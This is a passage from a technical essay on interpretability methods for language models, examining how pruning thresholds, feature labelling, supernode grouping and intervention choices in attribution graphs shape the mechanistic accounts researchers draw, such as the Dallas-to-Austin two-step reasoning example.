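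Real graphs usually have more than one feature per step, so the effect of pruning is harder to predict. The "Texas" supernode in Hanna and colleagues' Gemma graph, for example, contains six features. A step like this can survive pruning, since some of its features might remain when others are removed. But pruning comes before grouping, so each feature is kept or removed separately. In the example above, the third node survives at 0.8 with a share of 0.12. If six features had a share of 0.02 each instead, they would all rank last and be pruned together, although their combined influence would be the same. Larger dictionaries tend to split features in this way, so an analyst who switches to a larger dictionary and keeps the same threshold may lose a step.

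### Other defaults and other rules

The default pruning thresholds in Hanna and colleagues' documentation are 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, the same as in Ameisen and colleagues. But in the library's paper, the links to the two finished case studies set the pruning threshold to 0.6 for the Dallas prompt and 0.7 for the Spanish one. The documentation also limits the graph to 7,500 feature nodes. On longer prompts, this limit prunes the graph before the thresholds are applied, because the software has to estimate which features are influential while it is still building the graph. Draye and colleagues use this library to prune their graphs, so its defaults can easily spread to work with other transcoders.

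Several papers keep the general idea but change the order of the steps. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, uses the same absolute values and formula for B but merges token positions first. A feature active at five positions is then ranked once, whereas Ameisen and colleagues would rank it five times. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing facts stored in a model, prunes edges first and then removes any node that no longer contributes to another. A node therefore needs at least one strong enough outgoing edge to stay in the graph. One whose influence is spread over many weak edges could rank highly under Ameisen and colleagues' method but be removed by *SCAN*.

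*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a much simpler rule, dropping every edge whose absolute strength is below a small fixed value. The rule doesn't depend on what else is in the graph, but it is based only on the direct effect of one node on the next, regardless of whether the target matters for the output. It therefore keeps strong edges into irrelevant features and may drop weak edges on the main route to the answer.

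*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) gives the most systematic comparison of rankings. It replaces the influence threshold with a fixed budget of K features per prompt (K between 50 and 800) and compares five ways of choosing them. The simplest keeps the features with the highest activation. Another switches features off one at a time and measures the effect. The paper's own main method compares a prompt with an altered version and multiplies the change in each feature's activation by a gradient-based estimate of how much that change affects the output.

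They then measured how far the replacement model's output was from the original model's when only the chosen features were kept. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B has to work out which of two people a sentence is about to name, the KL divergence at K = 50 ranged from 1.22 for the best method to 1.59 for ranking by activation. At K = 200, the three best methods were almost identical (0.85 to 0.87), while ranking by activation still gave 1.32. Some rankings are clearly worse than others, but the better ones give similar results in large graphs and differ most in the small graphs that people can read. Even in small graphs, the gaps between the better methods were small compared with the variation from prompt to prompt.

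Chen and colleagues also describe a real feature in the position of "Texas" in the invented example. It is a layer-0 feature that responds to words beginning with J, such as "Java" and "Jacob", and under their main ranking it fell just below the cut. They have a second version of the method that gives extra credit to borderline features that work well in combination. For a borderline feature b and a feature c that is already safely in the graph, the bonus depends on

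Syn(b, c) = M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c})

where M is how much of the original behaviour a set of features restores. A positive value means that the two features together do more than the sum of what they do separately. The J feature had a positive value with a layer-5 feature for given names, and with the bonus it stayed in the graph. Chen and colleagues interpret the pair as a two-step process in which the model uses the spelling of a word to help recognise it as a name. Under the first ranking, an analyst would have had only the second step to look at.

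The bonus is reasonable, since ranking features separately will miss those that matter only in combination. But it adds more choices, including how heavily to weight it (Chen and colleagues multiply it by 3) and which features count as borderline. It also deliberately favours features that fit together, which are the ones most likely to make a coherent story. KL divergence at K = 50 is lower with the bonus (1.22, against 1.33 without it), which is some evidence that the rescued features matter to the output. But this figure is an average over whole sets, so it doesn't show whether the J feature in particular matters.

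### What to report

An analyst can address much of this with little extra work by reporting more about the graph. The most useful addition is to show the result at several node thresholds, such as the four in Ameisen and colleagues' table, and say whether the account changes. The analyst can also give the lowest threshold at which each step the account relies on appears. In the seven-node example this is 0.85 for "Texas", which is more informative than a diagram at 0.8 or 0.9. The report should also name the transcoder, the treatment of negative edges and the rule for the node that crosses the threshold, because readers need them to interpret the number. Repeating the analysis with a second transcoder, where one exists, takes more work but tests a larger assumption. A full multiverse analysis would cover every combination of these choices.

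Analysts should also report how much influence the error nodes carry before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues both count pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph, so a low score could mean either that the transcoder missed a lot or that the analyst cut a lot. The analyst can fix the second problem by restoring nodes, but can't interpret what the transcoder missed. Analysts can also score the final diagram, counting only the features they placed in supernodes, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* does. Ameisen and colleagues intentionally don't score their diagrams because the diagrams leave out "boring" parts. That is a fair reason not to expect a high score, but readers would still benefit from seeing it.

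For the "telephone" prompt, a replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. With the per-layer transcoders, that share is 63%. An account of the rest may be correct, but a different mechanism in the unexplained part could still be responsible for much of the output. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues say that error nodes obscure the important circuits "in many cases".

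## Labelling features and grouping them into supernodes

After pruning, each feature in the graph has a layer and an index number but no name. To turn the graph into an account, the analyst must decide what each feature means and which features to treat as a single step. Most of the words in the finished account come from these decisions. The Dallas account, for example, mentions Texas because the researchers gave that name to a group of features.

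### How a feature gets its label

A feature's label is based on the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found features near the model's input and output easiest to label. Many features in early layers respond to one word or a few closely related words, and many in late layers promote particular next words and so get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labelling them may take all three kinds of evidence. The researchers sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human ones more reliable.

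A feature's neighbours are useful evidence for its label, but using them can lead an analyst to fit the label to the explanation they are already forming. Imagine a middle-layer feature that is active on texts about Texas, cattle ranching and oil. In the Dallas graph, it receives input from "Dallas" and promotes "say Austin", so an analyst would naturally call it "Texas". In the graph for a prompt about beef prices, they might call the same feature "cattle". Each label could be the best description of what the feature does on that prompt. But the analyst can't use the "Texas" label as evidence that the model reaches "Austin" from "Dallas" by way of Texas, because they chose the label partly by looking at "Dallas" and "say Austin".

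If the analyst instead labels the feature only from the texts that activate it, before seeing its connections, the analysis could have failed to find a route through Texas. But an ambiguous feature may then get a vague label or none. A reasonable compromise is to record the evidence for each label, so that readers can see which steps in the account don't depend on the story.

### Labelling errors on addition

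Addition is a rare case in which researchers can check a label against every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues measured how strongly features responded to all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b between 0 and 99. They report that they had made "numerous mistakes" when labelling these features from example texts. For instance, they had read one feature as "the sum ends in 5" because the next number in the example texts ended in 5, but the feature was active when one of the added numbers ended in 6 and the other in 9.

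The labels "sum ends in 5" and "_6 + _9" both fit the prompt being studied, 36+59. But on 37+58, which also equals 95, a "sum ends in 5" feature should be active and a "_6 + _9" feature should not. Someone who looks only at texts that activate the feature will never see this case.

The error matters because it removes a step from the mechanism. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If it reads the two numbers directly, each number makes its own contribution to the total, so the totals f satisfy

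f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly, adds their contributions, and is active when the total is above a threshold. If it is active on 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, because the two pairs contain the same numbers and so have the same combined total. Neither 1+3 nor 2+4 equals 5, so a feature can't detect a sum in general this way. The model needs intermediate features for particular combinations, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, and "_6 + _9" is one of them. An analyst who labels it "sum ends in 5" will describe the model as going from digits to sum in one step, which is impossible.

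The researchers also struggled to distinguish features that estimate the sum at different levels of precision, and they couldn't always tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or whether those inputs were just common in the dataset. They expect labelling to be much harder for features related to refusing requests, which come in "dozens of gradations". For most features there is no equivalent of the addition table, so nobody knows how many published labels contain similar errors.

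Labels can also be too general. None of Haiku's features was active on all twelve of the "during" prompts described earlier, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" promotes the word only in some contexts. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that each such feature might represent a particular reason for saying "during". In feature absorption, specific features take over some of the cases that a more general feature would otherwise respond to, so the general feature might respond to US cities except New York and Los Angeles. An analyst would probably label it "US cities" and might never notice the exceptions.

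### How features become supernodes

Grouping partly compensates for narrow features. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three connect to the same later features. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one unit. In a prompt about cameras, separating them might make sense.

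How the researchers group features depends on the claim they want to make. They have some general preferences, such as grouping features that promote each other and affect later features in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, by what the features write to the model or by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They describe the process as "inherently somewhat subjective".

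They also include some polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things. A supernode in their graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" contains features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Including the last one is defensible, since the prompt doesn't mention synergy and the feature may well carry information about Jordan. But a polysemantic feature is likely to have at least one meaning that fits the proposed explanation. If one relevant meaning is enough to include a feature, it is hard to find one that clearly doesn't belong.

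Ameisen and colleagues did not measure the coherence of their supernodes or score their final diagrams, and left readers to judge whether the groupings are sensible. It is useful that readers can inspect the features in a published supernode, but they can't tell from this which other groupings would have looked equally sensible.

### How grouping changes the arrows

After grouping features, the analyst has to combine many edges into one arrow between each pair of supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the strength of the arrow from a source supernode s to a target supernode t as

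E(t, s) = Σ_i (x_i · Σ_j A′_ij) / Σ_i x_i

where i runs over the features in the target and j over the features in the source. For the example below, take A′_ij to be the share of feature i's input that comes from feature j, and x_i (which they call frac_external) to be the share of feature i's input that comes from outside its own supernode. The formula adds up the contributions of the source features, then averages over the target features. Target features that get most of their input from their own group count for less.

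In an invented graph with two "say Austin" features, the first gets all its input from outside the group, so its x is 1. The second gets half its input from the first, so its x is 0.5.

| Source feature | Share of input to first "say Austin" feature | Share of input to second "say Austin" feature | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "Texas" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
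| "Texan cities" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

For "Dallas", the weighted average is (1 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10) / 1.5 = 0.30. (The remaining input comes from features outside the table.)

The analyst now has to decide whether to group "Texan cities" with "Texas" or with "Dallas". "Texas" is a reasonable choice because the feature's meaning has to do with the state. The arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" is then 0.45 and the arrow from "Dallas" is 0.30, so the two-step route looks strongest. "Dallas" is also reasonable because the feature is active on that word. The arrow from "Dallas" is then 0.50 and the arrow from "Texas" is 0.25, so the shortcut looks strongest. Both diagrams are built from the same features and edges.

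This happens because the formula adds up the source features, so adding features to a supernode can only strengthen its outgoing arrows. An analyst can handle an ambiguous feature by drawing the diagram both ways or by giving the feature its own box. In this example, the separate box leaves "Dallas" slightly ahead of "Texas", 0.30 to 0.25, which is weaker support for a story than either of the other diagrams suggests.

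### Language models as annotators

Labelling and grouping one graph by hand can take an hour or two. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the task to GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, at a cost of roughly 5 to 60 cents per graph. They used graphs from Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders. The process has four steps:

1. The annotator describes each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses.
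2. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, leaving out those that seem irrelevant.
3. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, usually adding them to existing supernodes or leaving them out.
4. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, renaming unclear ones and dropping irrelevant ones.

The annotator doesn't see the edges between features, so a feature's neighbours can't influence its label. But it sees the prompt throughout, and it sees the model's three most likely next tokens when it forms groups. A language model that reads "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "Austin" can easily guess that there should be a "Texas" group. Patel and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the annotator to take group names from the feature descriptions. But they also encourage a coherent account by asking for "a cohesive attribution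 graph" and telling the annotator to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted output. If the model used an unexpected mechanism, the annotator might mistake some of the relevant features for irrelevant ones and leave them out.

The main test used 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The annotator produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country on 97 of them. On two of the others, the annotator missed suitable features in the graph, and on the third, the pruned graph contained none. Patel and colleagues found that suppressing these supernodes in Gemma made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activations made it more likely, so the groups contain features that affect the answer. But all 100 prompts required an intermediate step, so the test can't show how often the annotator would produce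 such a group when no intermediate step was needed.

The result also depends on the units in the graph. Patel and colleagues repeated the test using Gemma's neurons instead of transcoder features. The annotator placed only 22% of the neurons in supernodes, compared with 60% of the features. On a prompt about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not among the neurons. Someone who saw only the neuron graph might conclude that the model doesn't use Vermont as an intermediate step.

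#### Comparison with human groupings

Patel and colleagues also compared the annotator with people on 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had labelled by hand. They summarised each supernode in a short description and gave a language model two tasks: picking out a member of the supernode from ten feature descriptions, and finding the five texts out of ten that activate features in the supernode.

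| Grouping | Finds the right feature | Finds the right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Annotator, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Annotator, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The first task favours the annotator, which limits what its large lead shows. The annotator forms groups from one-line feature descriptions, and the task is to decide which one-line descriptions go together. People may group features for reasons that don't appear in a description, such as shared connections. On the second task, which uses the original texts, the human and annotator groups scored almost the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored slightly higher (72.0%, against 70.9% for the annotator's full grouping).

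The results on addition show more clearly what these scores miss. Patel and colleagues ran the annotator on about 200 addition prompts, and a language model then sorted the names of the resulting 1,885 supernodes. Only 12 names described anything like a step in arithmetic. Most were labels such as "digit tokens" or "plus signs", and some were odder, such as "year digits". In the two graphs they show, no supernode represents a lookup step like those Ameisen and colleagues found in Haiku. Some of the difference could come from Gemma or its transcoders. But the annotator is also instructed to rely mainly on example texts, which had misled Ameisen and colleagues too.

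Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on the first task and 70% on the second. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works. For example, the label "digit tokens" can accurately describe a supernode's members without explaining anything about how the model adds.

When graphs take little effort to annotate, it is also easier to search them for interesting stories. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, used another language model to select ten for review, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contains river features although the prompt doesn't mention water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model is planning ahead to name a river. This is plausible, but "North Fork"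 is a common name for part of a river, so river features might simply be how the model arrives at "Fork". The search is a good way to find hypotheses, but it selects graphs for looking surprising, so those graphs are weak evidence that the surprising explanation is correct.

### Labelling with probe prompts

Probe prompting takes a different approach, labelling a feature by how it responds to new sentences. The first version dates from November 2025, and the latest is by Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. For each graph, a language model identifies the main concepts and writes four or five short probe sentences about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software then measures where in each sentence each feature is most active and applies fixed rules in order:

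1. If the feature peaks on the same token in at least 80% of the probes and has no other peak, it represents that token.
2. If it is in layer 7 or later and consistently peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", it is a "say X" feature. X is the nearest content word within seven tokens, in a direction that depends on the function word.
3. If its activity is spread widely across the probes, it represents a relationship.
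4. Most remaining features represent a concept, and take the name of the content word on which they are most active.

Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

Checking a feature on probe prompts can correct a label that looks right on the original prompt. One feature in layer 20 peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so an analyst might think it detects that word. On the probes, it also peaks on "the" and "as", in each case just before "capital". The rules therefore label it "say capital". The prediction that followed from the first label was wrong on the probes.

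The choice of probes limits the labels a feature can get. The language model writes the probes from a list of concepts that it expects to find in the graph, so its expectations influence the labels. In the November 2025 version, a feature in layer 1 received the label "(Texas) related" because its combined activation was 101 on "Texas", compared with 91 on each of "Dallas" and "state". With slightly different probes, it could have been labelled "Dallas" or "state". Neuronpedia's automatic label for the same feature was "AssemblyCulture".

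Labels can also change from one graph to the next. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, whose state capital is Sacramento. Fifteen features labelled "say Austin" in the first graph were labelled "say Sacramento" in the second. Birardi and Paulo consider this appropriate, since each label describes what the feature does on that prompt. But a feature that can promote either city isn't specifically a "say Austin" feature, and something like "say a capital" might be more accurate. Labelling it "say Austin" in a diagram implies that the model has already settled on Austin at that point, which these features alone don't establish.

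#### Do the labels predict anything?

Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by trying to swap one answer for another. To change the model's answer for a state capital from Sacramento to Austin, for example, they suppressed features with California labels, amplified features with Texas labels, and checked whether the model named Austin. They compared this with two controls. One used random features from outside the labelled groups, matching the number of labelled features in each layer. The other used the most influential features in each graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled ones.

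| Task | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

(The last control covers only 56 of the 90 swaps for painters, and the difference there is not statistically significant.)

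The labelled groups did far better than the controls on the first three tasks, so the labels carry information about which features promote which answers. Random features often removed the original answer but almost never produced the intended new one. Without the controls, a researcher might mistake general disruption for evidence that the labels are right.

The percentages for labelled groups are optimistic, though. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a better strength when a swap failed, and counted the best result. For the random control, they took the best of three sets of features, with the same search over strengths. With all the groups together and one fixed strength, the labelled features succeeded on 31.4% of the state capitals and 6.7% of the books. This is still better than random features, which got 4.6% and 0.0% at that strength.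 (The 4.6% is hard to reconcile with the 0.7% in the table, which should be at least as high because it counts the best of several attempts, but both are far below the corresponding results for labelled groups.)

They also compared their groups with a human labelling of the Dallas graph. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, swaps using their groups worked for 40 states and swaps using the human groups worked for 38. When they shuffled the labels on the human-selected features, none of the swaps worked. This is a good test of the human labels because they could easily have failed it. But it involves only one target graph, and the shuffled version amplified features with less total influence.

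The similar scores come from very different groupings. The human labeller placed 21 features in five supernodes, while the automated method placed 458 in eight. The swap test can reject a bad grouping, but here it can't show which of two reasonable ones better matches the model's own steps.

Some failures suggest specific labelling errors. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer from Vermont's capital to Kansas's, the model named Hutchinson, which is in Kansas but isn't the capital. They think the features in the "Kansas" group represent cities in Kansas. When they amplified the "company" features to try to swap the founder of Microsoft for the founder of Oculus, the model named a product, the Rift. They offer these explanations as hypotheses because they formed them after seeing the failures.

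### What automation fixes

Automated methods make labelling easier to repeat. Another researcher can run the same rules or instructions, see where a label came from and apply the method to thousands of graphs. Automation also helps with blind labelling, because the expected result is easier to hide from software than from the person who built the graph.

Researchers still make choices, but they now make them when they set the instructions, probes and cut-offs. The November 2025 version of probe prompting put 39 features from a Dallas graph into 13 supernodes, with seven of the features in a group called "is". The 2026 version, which keeps many more features, has eight supernodes and no such group. Each version can give repeatable results even though the two differ.

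The choice of cut-offs may be fairly harmless. Birardi and Paulo say they haven't formally tested how sensitive the rules are, but they report in an appendix that moving each of the four main cut-offs by 10% changed the roles of at most 1.5% of features. They also say they fixed the cut-offs before running the full set of swaps. The choice of four roles is less well supported. When they clustered the same measurements without the rules, the best number of clusters was 8, 10 or 13, depending on the criterion, and they describe their four roles as a deliberate simplification.

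A repeatable label can still be wrong. An annotator that sees only texts in which the next number ends in 5 could label a "_6 + _9" feature "sum ends in 5" every time. To find the mistake, someone has to test the label on a case like 37+58, where the sum ends in 5 but the numbers being added don't end in 6 and 9.

### Are the variables subjective?

Some interpretability researchers argue that no method can remove human judgement from this step, because causal inference needs variables and the mathematics of causation doesn't define them. Someone has to define "Texas" and "say Austin" before asking whether one causes the other. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made a similar point about medicine in *Does Water Kill?* (2016). The question "Does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, since losing weight through exercise is very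 different from losing it through illness. Likewise, "suppress Texas" is a different intervention depending on whether the group includes the "Texan cities" feature.

According to this argument, an experiment can only reject accounts that use the variables the researcher chose, and accounts that use other variables are never considered. Using smaller units doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide what they mean. Nor does learning the units automatically, because someone chose the learning method and judged that its results looked sensible. Circuit tracing fits this quite well, since Ameisen and colleagues chose how sparse to make their transcoders partly by what looked interpretable.

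The researchers who make this argument recommend defining each variable in plain language, having people check samples against the definition, and publishing the labelling procedure as well as the code. They draw on the statistician David Freedman, who praised John Snow's 1854 investigation of cholera in *Statistical Models and Shoe Leather* (1991). Snow went from house to house to find out which company supplied each home's water, and Freedman argued that no statistical technique could have replaced this work.

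One reply is that claims about subjectively chosen variables can still be objectively true or false. People can choose whether to describe a feature by the digits it reads or the sum it helps produce. But the claim that the feature is active whenever the sum ends in 5 is false, whichever description they prefer.

Some choices lead to better predictions than others, which narrows the options but doesn't leave only one. The swaps with shuffled labels failed completely, so the original labels must have captured something about the model. But the very different human and automated groupings of the Dallas graph did about equally well.

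If an analyst publishes the reasons for grouping "Texan cities" with "Texas", readers can disagree with the choice, but they can't see that the other choice would have reversed the strongest arrows unless someone draws both diagrams. A published definition is most useful when the analyst also states what results would show that the label is wrong. For a "Texas" group, the analyst could list sentences about Oklahoma, Texan cattle and the television series Dallas, state which should activate the features, and report the results with the label.

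## Testing the account by intervention: which results could have gone the other way

A labelled diagram is a set of claims about causes. If the "Texas" features lead the model to "Austin", changing them in the original model should change its answer. Until someone checks this, the account only describes the replacement model. An early write-up of probe prompting, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, relied instead on graph scores and on labels staying stable across prompts, with interventions planned for later.

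Although interventions act on the original model, agreement with the graph does not always confirm the account. The usual procedure forces some results to agree even if the account is wrong. Other results would be very surprising unless the account were at least roughly right. Published figures can show both kinds side by side, so readers need to know how the procedure works to tell them apart.

### Constrained patching

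The main procedure in the Anthropic papers is constrained patching, which Ameisen and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer, along with the attention patterns.
2. Choose which features to change, what to set them to, and a range of layers. The last layer in the range is the intervention layer.
3. Run the model again. At each layer in the range, replace the MLP's output with the recorded output plus the change in each feature's activation times what that feature writes to that layer.
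4. After the intervention layer, let the remaining MLP layers compute their outputs as usual from the altered residual stream. Keep the attention patterns fixed throughout.
5. Compare the feature activations and output probabilities with those from the first run.

For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and the analyst sets it to −4, each MLP output in the range changes by −8 times the vector the feature writes to that layer.

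The MLP layers inside the range don't respond to the change, because the procedure overwrites their outputs. This avoids counting an effect twice. Suppose a cross-layer feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the activity in layer 3 partly results from the activity in layer 2. Adding the change at layer 2 would already alter layer 3, so adding it again at layer 3 would exaggerate the feature's effect.

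Ameisen and colleagues also describe an alternative, iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the range and so includes knock-on effects there. But it encodes and decodes features repeatedly, so errors can build up. It also uses the replacement model to calculate those knock-on effects, although the question is whether the original model has them.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the experiment can't show whether suppressing "Dallas" would have made the model draw information from different words.

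### Effects that can't fail

The intervention layer determines what an experiment can test. Suppose a model has a "Dallas" feature in layer 3, a "Texas" feature in layer 6 and a "say Austin" feature in layer 12. The graph connects "Dallas" to "say Austin" both through "Texas" and by a direct edge. The analyst suppresses "Dallas", starting at layer 3.

| Intervention layer | Effect on "Texas" | Effect on "say Austin" |
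|---|---|---|
| 5 | Guaranteed by the direct edge | Could fail, because layers 6 to 11 of the original model are free to respond |
| 11 | Guaranteed by the direct edge | Guaranteed by the direct edge, with the route through "Texas" blocked |

In the second row, "Texas" becomes less active, but this has no effect because the MLP outputs from layers 6 to 11 are fixed at their recorded values. "Say Austin" also becomes less active, but only because of the shortcut. An analyst could report either experiment as "suppressing Dallas weakens Texas and say Austin", but only the first experiment tests whether the original model has the two-step route.

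The method's developers acknowledge that direct effects do little to validate a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues explain that if feature A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A produces the effect on B "for free", and the interesting question is what happens to C. Lindsey and colleagues call direct effects before the intervention layer "trivial" as validation. The direct effect follows from the same weights and frozen attention patterns that the researchers used to draw the edge.

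Knock-on effects are worth testing because results past the intervention layer can differ from the graph. A direct effect may be real but too weak to matter next to mechanisms that the graph missed, or a knock-on effect may exist only in the replacement model. The original model might also compensate for the change, for instance by activating components that were inactive before.

Some findings of *no* effect are also guaranteed. A change can't affect features in earlier layers, and in models of this kind it can't affect features on earlier words. In the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" groups in turn. Each suppression had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group, which they interpret as confirming two parallel paths. But "sport" comes after "Jordan", so suppressing "sport" could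 not have changed a feature on "Jordan". The reverse test is informative because suppressing "Michael Jordan" could have changed "sport" substantially, but it had little effect.

Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output the most important validation, partly because outputs are easy to interpret. This seems right as long as the intervention layer leaves enough of the model free to change. If the intervention range extended to the last layer, the procedure would fix every later MLP output, and the direct effect on the answer would be nearly as predictable as the direct effect on "Texas".

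### Swapping Texas for California

The Dallas experiments include both weak and strong tests of the two-step account. When Lindsey and colleagues set the "Dallas" group to −2 times its original activation, the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups fell to 0%, and Haiku's most likely answers became "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%). The model still named state capitals, which is striking because a merely disrupted model could have produced almost anything. But this result doesn't distinguish two-step reasoning from memorisation. If Haiku had memorised a link from "Dallas" to "Austin" and separately represented that the answer should be a capital, suppressing "Dallas" would also push it towards another capital.

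Changing the "Texas" features is a better way to separate the two explanations, because pure memorisation gives those features no role. Suppressing them at −2× reduced the probability of "Austin" from 98% to single figures. The researchers then tried a more specific test. They ran a similar prompt about the state containing Oakland, found the "California" features, and added these to the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas". They repeated this with four other places:

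| Prompt that supplied the features | Features added | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State containing Oakland | California | +2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| State containing Savannah | Georgia | +2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | +8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Country containing Shanghai | China | +8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | +8× | Constantinople | 93% |

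These are risky predictions. "Sacramento" wasn't among the six most likely answers before the swap, so its probability was at most about 0.1%. General damage to the model would be very unlikely to raise it to 97%, and even less likely to produce the right capital in all five cases. Birardi and Paulo's later swaps in Gemma support this, since random features almost never produced the intended new answer.

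The swaps show that the injected features can steer the rest of the model to the matching capital. They are weaker evidence about how much the original answer depended on the "Texas" route. Suppose that on the unmodified prompt, Haiku got "Austin" mostly from the shortcut, and the "Texas" route contributed only a little. Strongly adding "California" could still make that weaker route determine the answer, so the swap would succeed even though a diagram with "Texas" as the main route would be wrong.

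A swap that worked at the features' ordinary activation would be the best evidence that the route matters in normal use. The swaps for the two US states needed a strength of +2×, and those for the other three places needed +8×. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for a province, country or empire might "fit" less naturally into a circuit for a prompt about a state. This is plausible, but they offer it to explain a difference they had already observed. The explanation would become testable if someone predicted that swaps for other US states would work at +2× and swaps for other countries wouldn't.

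### Choosing the layer

An analyst running one of these tests must choose the layers and strengths, and can usually still change both after seeing the first results. For the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues tested each group and chose the end layer that most suppressed the answer. That choice exaggerates the effect on the answer compared with a layer chosen in advance. It should exaggerate the effects on other groups less, because the researchers didn't select for those directly.

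To see how much choosing the best layer could matter, suppose that a wrong account has a 5% chance of passing a test at any one layer. If the analyst tries ten layers and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With three strengths at each layer, there are thirty tries, and the chance is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

So an account that would rarely pass a single test would probably pass at least one of thirty.

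Real layers aren't independent, which lowers these figures. An intervention ending at layer 8 makes almost the same changes as one ending at layer 9, so if one fails the other probably will too. If all ten layers always gave the same result, the chance would stay at 5%, the same as for one layer. If they behaved like three independent tries, it would be about 14%. Results at the three strengths are probably correlated too, since an effect that appears at −2× will often appear at −5×.

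The 5% is also only an illustration. No significance threshold fixes the rate here, so a researcher would have to estimate it by running the same search with wrong accounts or random groups of features. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a pass:

| Chance that a wrong account passes one try | After 10 independent tries | After 30 independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
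| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A wrong account might pass half the time if the prediction is only that a feature's activation will go down rather than up, and searching over layers makes that test nearly worthless. If the prediction is "Sacramento" and a wrong account would produce it once in a thousand tries, the chance of a false pass in thirty independent tries is about 3%. The freedom to choose a layer therefore undermines the Dallas swaps much less than it undermines a claim that one group of features weakens another.

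A layer sweep can also be a good test if the analyst predicts its whole shape. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through groups such as "say _A" and "say DA_", which are in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues reasoned that the effect of suppressing "Analytics" should level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the intervention's end layer moved later, because constrained patching would block more of the downstream effects. They found that interventions were indeed most effective when they ended before those layers. If "Analytics" had acted mainly through its direct edge to the answer, there would have been no reason to expect the effect to shrink there. Reporting only the most effective layer would have left out this evidence.

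### Choosing the strength

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the model's answer, so they commonly set it to a negative multiple of its original activation. When they add a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often set it far above its typical activation.

Large negative strengths can make a small contribution look essential. In the invented example from earlier, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 contributes 2 units to "say Austin" through an edge of weight 0.5. Suppose "say Austin" receives 8 units in total and switches off if that total falls to zero.

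| "Texas" set to | Input lost | Input left for "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| −1× | 4 | 4 |
| −2× | 6 | 2 |
| −5× | 12 | −4 (switched off) |

"Texas" supplies a quarter of the input in this example, but a figure with only the last row would show that suppressing "Texas" eliminated "say Austin". The effect is in the right direction at every suppression strength, but how important the feature appears depends almost entirely on that strength.

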